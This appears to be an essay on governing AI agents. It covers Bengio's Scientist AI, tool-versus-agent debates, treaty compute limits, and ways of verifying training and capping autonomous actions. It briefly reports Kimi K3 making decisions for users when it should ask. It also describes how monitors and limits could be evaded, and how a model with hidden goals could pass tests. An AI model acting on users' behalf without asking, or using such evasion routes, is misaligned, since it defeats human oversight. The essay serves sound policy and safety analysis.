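Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a general system whose training is also visibly different. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but has no goals. They divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, but in their view a program that only learns to classify its data accurately has none. They think an AI needs all three properties to pose the worst risks, so they would keep the intelligence, remove the goals and restrict the system's actions to giving probabilities. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, add that each property is a matter of degree.

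The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories to explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

A theory gets more weight the better it fits the data and the shorter it is. If two theories fit equally well but one takes 10 more bits to write down, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight. Suppose a theory with a weight of 0.8 gives a 10% chance of rain tomorrow, and a rival with a weight of 0.2 gives 60%. The answer is a 20% chance of rain (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20). Given the data and the starting assumptions, only one answer is correct, so an ideal system could not pick an answer for its effect on the listener, though a real neural network would only approximate that ideal.

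*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scientist AI should be trained. Software first rewrites the source material, recording measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and nearly everything else as something that somebody said. A forum post claiming that garlic cures colds becomes a record that a certain person made this claim on a certain date. The model has to estimate separately whether garlic cures colds. An ordinary language model learns to write more posts like this one, while Scientist AI is supposed to learn why somebody wrote it. It should likewise learn to explain text in which people lie or pursue goals, rather than to imitate it.

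The other main requirement is *consequence invariance*. Nothing in the training may reward the model for what its answers bring about in the world. Bengio and colleagues suggest an objective, J, with two parts:

J = J_past(explanations; data) + J_future(forecasts; sg(explanations))

The first part measures how well the model's explanations account for the fixed data. The second trains the model's forecasts to follow from those explanations. The "sg" stands for "stop gradient", an instruction that prevents the second part from changing the explanations. Training therefore can't alter the model's account of the past to produce a more convenient forecast. An inspector could look for this instruction in the code, although Bengio and colleagues have not yet shown that it satisfies the formal version of their requirement.

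### What an inspector would find

The table compares the training records of a protein predictor, Scientist AI as designed, and an agent trained with RL.

| | Protein predictor | Scientist AI | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Measured structures | Statements marked as fact or as somebody's claim | Tasks and environments |
| Model's output | A shape | A probability | Actions |
| Basis of the score | Distance from the measurement | Fit to the fixed data | Success at the task |
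| Returned during an attempt | Nothing | Nothing from outside | The result of each action |

An inspector would have to read these records for their meaning, because the vocabulary could mislead. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that Scientist AI could use generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with probability proportional to a "reward". For a world model, the objects are theories and the reward is each theory's probability given the data, so a search for the word "reward" would raise a false alarm. The training data might also include trajectories, since a system that predicts what agents do needs examples of their behaviour.

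The inspector would also have to check how the developer chose the final checkpoint. Companies often release several versions and keep the one customers like best, as Cursor did with Composer. Bengio and colleagues forbid this because it selects a model for its effects after release. They allow a developer to add what happened after a prediction to the data for a later training run, but only as another fact to explain.

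Training records would be better evidence of consequence invariance than tests of the finished model. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this property is difficult to certify from behaviour alone, since a model with a hidden goal could give the same answers as an honest one during a test.

### What LawZero has built so far

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million more from Canada and Germany.

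Its main result so far is a theorem. Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how far they are from the ideal answers, and consider what share of each group would be dangerous. Their bound is

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, a predictor that checked a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users, always in the harmful direction. They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards such a pattern.

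The multiplication is sound, but neither number can be calculated directly in practice. Experiments could show that R is too large, but experiments alone could not prove that it is small. The theorem also does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build around the predictor.

Much less has been reported from experiments. The 2026 paper lists what rewriting the data must achieve but contains no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *Research* page lists one experiment, in which existing open models with 8 to 32 billion weights could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, and no results from a trained Scientist AI. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing from NVIDIA to train and evaluate the core components at scale. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

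Those products will probably be *guardrails*, which estimate whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm and block it if the risk is too high. In The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, a LawZero employee calls a completely new model to rival ChatGPT or Claude only a "maybe". By late 2026, Scientist AI was a detailed design for a visibly non-agentic general system, but it was not yet evidence that such a system would be useful.

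### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed another way to get general ability without a general agent. He described a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded job with limited time and resources. One might translate a document, another design a circuit, and a third check the design for faults. The collection becomes general by covering more kinds of work. Developers can use AI services to build new ones, but people still choose the larger goals.

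Drexler separates learning from competence. A translation service can translate better than any person without learning while it works or having goals for what happens to its translations. Its developer can improve it in a separate process and then release a version that doesn't change in use.

His services would leave a readable training record. An inspector would find many runs, each with one kind of task and a score for that task. Some services might be agents to a small degree, such as one that repairs a faulty program, but they would be narrow, so a test for breadth together with length would not flag them.

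Developers have since adopted half of this plan. Moonshot and Microsoft train separate specialists but then combine them into one model, and Kimi K2.5's orchestrator takes over managing the others. To keep Drexler's services separate, a regulator would have to restrict merging, distillation, and the training of any model that manages others. A company would lose the convenience of using one model for everything and some skills that carry over between kinds of work.

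### Why tools tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, Gwern argues that tool AI is unstable because agents are worth more and better at learning.

The economic part of the argument starts with what customers want. A driver who asks for directions wants to arrive, preferably without driving. People also slow the work down. If a person's checks take up a share h of a job's time, even an infinitely fast AI can make the whole job at most 1/h times faster, or twice as fast if checks take half the time. Checking may also stop helping as the AI improves. In chess played with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later players left most of the play to the computer but still helped it win by choosing well among its suggestions. Gwern writes that from around 2007, human mistakes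 increasingly decided games.

Gwern's less obvious argument is that a system can learn more from the same data if it chooses well which part of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and when to consult outside software. Gwern uses "action" broadly enough to include all these choices. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always answer without acting, so it does as well as a tool where actions are useless and better where they help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting.

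The commercial record since 2024 supports much of this. DeepSeek and Cursor both moved to agents from models that only answered questions or completed code. DeepSeek did so partly to catch up with rivals. When Xiaomi trained its model as a coding agent, the model's general reasoning also improved, as one would expect from Gwern's argument.

Other evidence fits Gwern's argument less well. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale reasoned better than its agent-trained sibling, although longer answers explain at least part of its lead. Kimi K3 does not meet the assumption in Gwern's proof, because it sometimes makes decisions for the user when it should stop and ask. And many of the things Gwern counts as actions would not concern a regulator. R1, for example, learned to spend more computation on hard problems, but its user still made all the decisions. A developer can therefore keep much of the advantage in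 learning without building a prohibited agent.

One reply to the economic argument is that a rule exists to counteract this kind of pressure. Gwern accepts that legal regulation "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", but insists that the pressure will remain. The argument is about what companies do when agents are legal, and under a ban it would also indicate how much a company could gain by cheating, and so how thorough inspections would need to be.

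Finally, some tasks need only prediction, even when they seem to call for an agent. Gwern considers the choice of experiments one of an agent's advantages. Bengio and colleagues would have Scientist AI calculate which experiment is likely to reduce uncertainty the most. If two theories are equally probable and both predict the same result, the experiment can't distinguish between them. If they predict opposite results, it provides one bit of information, enough to settle the question. People can then run the experiment and add the result to the data.

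That leaves people in the laboratory, where they again limit the speed. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes systems that propose hypotheses, run the experiments in automated laboratories, process the results and start again. If these systems turn out to be much faster, a laboratory that keeps people in the loop would face the pressure that Gwern describes.

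### A good predictor in a loop

A predictor can also become an agent without any further training. In the online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter pointed out that a program trained only to classify chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as someone uses its outputs to choose moves.

The same trick would work with Scientist AI. To repair the calendar program, a harness could list several possible commands and ask for the probability that each would lead to a successful repair. If the answers were 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, the harness would run the second command, add the result to the record and ask again. In symbols, it chooses

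a* = the action a with the highest P(goal | history, do(a))

where do(a) means that somebody carries out the action. These are Karnofsky's two instructions for an agent: calculate the best action, then execute it.

A developer could not easily remove the system's ability to forecast the consequences of actions, because the guardrail depends on it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. Before releasing that number, the system estimates the probability of harm if it answers and if it stays silent. The risk from answering is 30%, so it withholds the answer. An agent needs the same kind of forecast to estimate whether an action will accomplish its task.

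Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. They propose having a second copy of the system check each question and answer for danger, and say that laws and treaties would have to back up technical measures. Anyone who obtained the weights could presumably run the system without the second copy.

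No one knows how well such an agent would perform. Ordinary question-answering models did badly when researchers put them in a loop without further training, but a system that accurately forecasts the results of actions might do much better. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists agentic extensions as a direction of its current research. In these extensions, separate code that people could audit would choose the actions.

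Bengio's approach still offers a safety advantage. In the calendar example, the goal is a line in the harness that anyone with access can read, while a model trained with agentic RL may have acquired goals that nobody wrote down. This gives a regulator who mainly fears hidden goals good reason to prefer Scientist AI, even when it runs in a loop. But preventing capable autonomous systems would also require controlling who holds the weights and what software they run around them.

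### A list of permitted recipes

Instead of looking for signs of agents, a regulator could forbid all training of powerful general models except by named recipes. The developer would have to show that a run followed one of them, and missing records would count against the developer. A short list might look like this:

| Recipe | What the records must show | Likely to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scientific prediction | Fixed measurements, and outputs of one kind | AlphaFold |
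| Imitation of single answers | No trajectories at any stage, including in a teacher's training | Some older chat models |
| RL on single answers | One action per attempt, scored by a fixed checker | DeepSeek-R1, if its base model passes |
| Scientist AI | Marked statements, and no reward or selection for effects after release | Nothing yet |

The list would have to specify what goes into the score and what comes back to the model, but not the exact formula. Developers constantly adjust their formulas, and whether GRPO divides by a standard deviation doesn't affect whether the model is an agent. Raising the maximum number of actions from 1 to 100 makes a large difference, even though developers may need to change only one setting to do it.

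RL on single answers is the hardest recipe to decide on. Leaving it off the list of permitted recipes would exclude every reasoning model trained like R1, but including it would let developers legally produce models that, like Kimi-Dev, need only a hundred or so trajectories to become agents. A regulator who permitted it would also have to control later fine-tuning, including fine-tuning by customers if the weights were public.

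Any version of the list would exclude most of today's leading products whose training details are public. Composer 2, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V3.2, LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 and K2-Horizon's largest model all learned from agent work. So did o3, because OpenAI trained it to make tool calls. Closed models such as Claude Fable 5.2 could not qualify unless their developers opened their records. The list would also exclude harmless products. Cursor's Tab only suggests code, but Cursor trained it on customers' reactions, and training of that kind is not one of the listed recipes. A small company that summarises medical letters would have to replace its open model if that model had ever learned from agents.

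In the invented example of 200 training runs, 4 produced prohibited agents, and 46 of the other 196 made no tool calls. If only those 46 runs followed a permitted recipe, the list would stop all 4 prohibited agents, but also 150 runs that did not produce one. The list replaces missed cases with false alarms, so a regulator would choose it only if one missed agent seemed worse than dozens of lost products.

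Users would lose unattended coding and long research jobs, but not necessarily web search. Ordinary software could search the web for the user's question and paste the results into the prompt, much like the predetermined queries Karnofsky would have allowed. This would probably provide only part of the benefit of letting the model search for itself. When search raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score on Humanity's Last Exam, the model could choose its own queries and try again after a poor result.

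Developers would also lose time, because they would need approval before trying a new method and, at least under the Scientist AI recipe, could not choose between versions by watching how customers respond. These restrictions could delay safety research too. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to make their guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model. If that model had learned from agents, as most now have, LawZero's first product would need an exemption from a list designed to favour systems like Scientist AI.

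## What do proposed agreements check instead, and does that avoid the problem?

A list of permitted training methods would require regulators to judge every method a developer wants to use. Under most proposed international agreements, inspectors would instead count chips and the arithmetic operations those chips perform, and would not need to know whether the resulting model answers questions or acts on its own.

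### Limits on the scale of training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which was still called the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky criticised it. The institute published the draft in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power that goes into training and forbid research that makes general-purpose training more effective. The limits are far below the 10²⁷ FLOP that Aguirre would allow:

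| Size of the training run | What the draft requires | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Nothing | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | All code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, if the run further trains an existing model | Prohibited | More than 73 days |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than 2 years |

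The last column matters because owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists.

Nothing in the table depends on whether a model is a tool or an agent. The draft's definition of a training run covers pretraining, fine-tuning and RL, so a developer would gain nothing by calling its product a tool. People could keep using existing models. The training limits don't apply to a harness, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the research ban could cover new ways of running a model.

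The institute's researchers would rather limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Two of them, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, had already written in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that rules would ideally ban dangerous development and deployment directly, but that "this objective is currently intractable" because people understand the dangers so poorly. They use large pretraining runs as a proxy but do not expect it to remain sufficient, because much of the danger will probably come from post-training and from running existing models.

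A compute limit doesn't reliably separate tools from agents. It would permit a small agent but forbid a very large Scientist AI, unless the coalition made an exception like those the draft allows for medical technology and self-driving cars. The institute could accept both results because it wants to stop general AI from becoming more capable in any form, but a government that wanted to keep tools and forbid agents could not accept them.

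### Checking what the computers did

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and four colleagues published in July 2025, explains how inspectors could enforce rules on large-scale AI. Companies would declare their large clusters and the models, data and code they ran on them. Inspectors would then check four things:

- The declared work happened as described.
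- That work complied with the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody had a large undeclared cluster.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do. Devices on the network cables could copy the data passing between chips, and inspectors could compare it with the declarations. Sensors could measure power use, while trusted computers could rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results match. The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer is meant to cover all four checks by itself, so a violator would have to defeat all six. The first three still need a lot of research.

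A tools-only rule would apply at the second check. Inspectors could use the technical layers to establish that a developer had trained on a particular set of trajectories, but they would still need a rule defining which trajectories are prohibited. Baker and colleagues treat writing effective rules as a separate, unsolved problem. Their scheme would therefore let inspectors trust the training records, but it wouldn't make the records easier to classify.

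The scheme also covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule about training data. Inspectors might verify that 90% of a frontier model's data follows the rule, but not necessarily all of it. Kimi-Dev's 100 trajectories would make up about one token in 1.8 million of a corpus the size of K2-Horizon's, and a developer could easily hide them in the 10% that inspectors didn't verify.

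Closer inspection would be politically difficult. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Daley expects similar trouble with AI, because a government that fears espionage will restrict access, and the added doubt will lead its rival to demand more access. Trajectories would be especially sensitive because they can contain a company's private code, its customers' requests and the tasks it hopes to automate next. An inspector would need to read them to tell a tool from an agent.

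Daley still considers verifying training compute defensible in the near term. A large run needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished. Training compute is not a permanent proxy for a model's abilities, because a reasoning model can gain abilities from more computation when it is used, without a new training run.

### Small runs and safe subjects

Compute limits postpone the classification problem, but it returns when an agreement allows exceptions. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to enforce a regime like the institute's. Barnett would still permit some training, for example with small compute budgets or in narrow, safe domains, and monitors would have to verify that the chips ran only approved work.

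AlphaFold would be an easy case for them. A harder case would be a company training an existing general model to manage hospital records, using RL in a simulated hospital computer system. Although the subject is medicine, the model would practise searching for information, recovering from errors and finishing long jobs alone. Xiaomi's experience with coding suggests that some of these skills could carry over to other work, and the model would probably keep most of its original general abilities. A monitor would have to decide whether the run was narrow by looking at the variety of tasks, the length of the attempts and the history of the base model, which are the same features that failed to separate tools from agents cleanly.

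Small runs are easier to define, but a great deal of agent training fits inside one. By the usual rules of thumb, running a model takes about two operations per active weight for each token, and training on that token takes about six more. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion weights for any one token, so RL on it would cost roughly

8 × 32 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token

The table shows how much RL would fit under each limit if each task gets eight attempts and each attempt takes 90,000 tokens, about as many as Grok 4.7 uses for a task on CursorBench.

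| Limit | Tokens | Attempts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP, no approval needed | 39 billion | 430,000 | 54,000 |
| 10²³ FLOP, the most allowed for an existing model | 390 billion | 4.3 million | 540,000 |

These estimates are generous because long inputs require extra arithmetic, which could reduce the totals by half or more. Even so, the smaller run could include far more than the 2,699 tasks on which Du and colleagues trained their coding agents. Their base model uses only about 3 billion weights per token, so the same amount of computation would allow roughly ten times as much training.

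Imitation needs much less. One pass over Kimi-Dev's 100 trajectories, with 72 billion weights, takes about

6 × 72 billion × 8.4 million ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

This is less than a two-thousandth of the amount that needs approval. At the speed the draft agreement assumes, 16 H100s would finish in about four minutes. All 5,016 trajectories would take about three hours.

The limits would still affect the leading developers. According to the draft, training DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on V3.2's post-training as on its pretraining, so if that pretraining used a similar amount of compute, the post-training alone took at least three times the permitted 10²³ FLOP. An agreement like this could therefore slow the development of the best agents, but it would not stop a developer from turning a capable existing model into a competent agent.

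A developer might also split its training into separate runs. If each of the nine specialists behind Kimi K3 counted as a separate run, the total could be many times the limit even if each run stayed under it. Inspectors would need a rule for adding up related runs, and they would have to trace the model's lineage to apply it.

The limits would also weaken over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² after about four years at the slower rate, or 14 months at the faster one. To prevent this, the draft bans research into better training methods, but much of that research needs little equipment. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that researchers developed about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3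 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s.

### Serving customers or generating attempts?

Under the draft agreement, a monitored data centre could run existing models for customers but could not carry out a large training run. Inspectors would have to tell the two apart, which is hardest when the training is RL, because RL spends so much of its time running the model. Gao and colleagues class generating attempts during RL and serving customers as the same kind of work, and note that the engineering teams behind them often share software.

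RL differs from serving customers in some ways. Gholipour and colleagues point out that customers send requests whenever they like, often in bursts, and expect quick replies. An RL system controls when its attempts start, repeats the same tasks, and is usually set up to finish a whole batch as soon as possible. The model also keeps changing during RL, while customers normally use a fixed version for some time. An inspector with access to the requests could look for a task that the model attempts sixteen times in a row. A developer could disguise this by spacing the attempts out, though that would be somewhat slower.

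Cursor's real-time RL uses its customers' sessions as the training attempts, so even a perfect record of the requests would show only people using a coding product. An inspector could find the training only by noticing that Cursor later used those sessions to update the weights.

Weight updates leave physical traces. Gargiulo and Kulp found that a single update can show up as a dip in a chip's electrical current even when the chip is otherwise running a model. They also recorded training they had disguised, for instance by splitting up the update or mixing in other work. Measurements inside the chip can help too, but some add a lot of overhead. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites an earlier system that recognised this kind of model use with 87% to 93% accuracy but added at least 1,200% overhead.

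The update can also take place in another building. Gao and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the chips serving customers may be in a separate data centre, linked to the training cluster at 10 to 200 gigabits per second. These chips could generate attempts and receive new weights from time to time without ever performing an update.

Scher and Thiergart's most promising method would divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. The slow connections can carry text, but not the constant exchange of updates in a large pretraining run. RL spread across pods needs much less traffic, because each pod only has to receive the latest weights. The best open models take up about a terabyte, which takes 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second. That might be tolerable, but at 100 megabits per second each transfer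 takes 22 hours, and a run with 1,000 updates would need two and a half years. A developer could avoid this delay by training only an adapter, since a one-gigabyte adapter would cross the slower link in 80 seconds.

The developer might not need a second pod, because at the draft's assumed speed, a single pod of 128 H100s could use up the whole allowance for further training of an existing model, 10²³ operations, in about nine days. Slow connections could stop the developer from secretly pretraining a new frontier model, but agent training on an old one could continue. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that the distinction between training and running a model may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation.

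### Reviewing code, data and finished models

If the pattern of computing isn't enough, inspectors can examine what went into the model and what came out. Scher lists 28 ways to verify a ban on certain AI research, while leaving open which research to ban. Several of these could also help inspectors identify agent training.

**Reviewing code.** Developers would submit the code for training on monitored clusters, and inspectors or an AI reviewer would look for methods that were new and relevant to frontier AI. This is easier than judging whether a run trains an agent, because inspectors can compare the code with a list of existing methods. But agentic RL is an existing method, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have published detailed accounts of theirs. A run that copied one could pass the review and still produce an agent. If a regulator removed agentic RL from the permitted methods, inspectors would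 have to identify it in code that can also train a model to give single answers.

Scher suggests that an agreement might restrict AI-written training data, and that inspectors could look for it with software that detects such text. This might flag many trajectories, since models write most of them, but it would also flag synthetic textbooks and reworded web pages. Scher also mentions a possible cap of 5% on computer code, combined with a limit on the model's score in tests of AI research. A run at the draft's upper limit could process about 5.2 trillion tokens if the model had 32 billion active weights. The cap would then allow 260 billion tokens of code, more than the 150 billion tokens in Kimi-Dev's entire mid-training. It might weaken a model's coding, but by itself it would leave plenty of room for agent training. Methods for proving which data a developer used are also not yet ready.

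**Testing for unexplained gains.** If an agreement froze both computing power and research, models should stop improving, so a sudden improvement would suggest a violation. This could work quite well for agent training, because it can produce gains as large as those of Kopiczko and colleagues' students. The inspector would have to use the same harness and the same time and token limits in both tests, since a better harness can also raise a score. A developer could defeat the comparison by submitting the model without its adapter. Scher warns that models increasingly recognise tests and that nobody can reliably predict how much a change in training will improve a model. An unexpected score would therefore justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a violation.

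**Running only approved models.** Monitored chips could be restricted to models on an approved list. If the chips could reliably identify a model's weights, this would stop a company from secretly retraining an approved model and running the new version on them. Scher notes that the closest precedent, software meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record. Even if the restriction worked perfectly, it would identify only the model, not the harness, which can run on an ordinary computer elsewhere and send its requests over the internet.

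Inspectors would have to monitor an approved model's inputs and outputs, including its tool calls, to see what it is doing. Scher lists this as another mechanism, in which software scans the text for prohibited research. The monitoring records would show how many actions the model had taken since a person last intervened, and would also contain everything customers had typed.

The institute's draft avoids such monitoring by assuming that existing models are safe to run. This assumption is based on the models of August 2025, which did not seem capable enough to contribute much to creating superintelligence. Scher now expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect. If one of those systems could build a dangerous successor, inspectors would have to control how people used it, which is much harder than controlling its training. Barnett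 notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. There is also no known way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

### Limits on how long a system may act alone

A regulator could accept that training no longer reveals much and instead limit how far a system operates autonomously, as Osogami proposes. Before deployment, a company would give the regulator three things: a list of the actions the system may take by itself, the number it may take before a person intervenes, and evidence that shorter sequences of actions have been safe. The count could exclude reasoning and cover only actions that affect something outside the system.

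With a limit of four actions, the agent repairing the calendar program could search for "February", open the file, edit the check and run the tests. It would then have to stop and report that two tests had failed. The user could look at the failures and let it continue, much as in the chat version. Kimi K3 could count as a tool system under this limit, whatever its training records contained. A regulator would only need to decide whether a reasoning model with web search may make 5 searches or 50, not whether it is "really" an agent.

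Osogami would also count the actions of a group of agents together, using a graph that shows which actions depend on which. Otherwise, a company could evade the limit by having one agent start twenty others that take four actions each. The count for Kimi K2.5's orchestrator would then include the dozens of steps its sub-agents take, as well as its own two. Osogami has no solution for independent agents that cooperate by chance.

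The rule would be easiest to enforce where one company runs the model for everyone else. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes cloud providers as a natural point for oversight, because they can check individual requests and the deployed system, including its tools and harness. A provider could log each action and cut off a session at the limit. It would also have to check that the next four actions were approved by a person and not by a script that always clicks "continue".

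The main weakness is that the model can still do more than the limit allows. A provider might restrict Kimi K3 to four actions, but anyone with a copy of the weights could let it work for two days by changing a number in the harness. Osogami suggests building the limit into the agent's objective, so that it finishes in time or shuts down. If the weights were public, someone could probably remove that behaviour with a little fine-tuning. He acknowledges that this would not stop malicious users from getting around the rules, and relies on legal penalties to deter them.

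Those penalties could be imposed only if somebody noticed the violation. The largest cluster that the draft agreement would leave unmonitored has 16 H100s, with 1.28 terabytes of memory in total. A model the size of Kimi K2.5, with a trillion weights, takes up about a terabyte if each weight is stored in one byte. The cluster could therefore hold such a model, and its owner could run it for as many steps as they liked.
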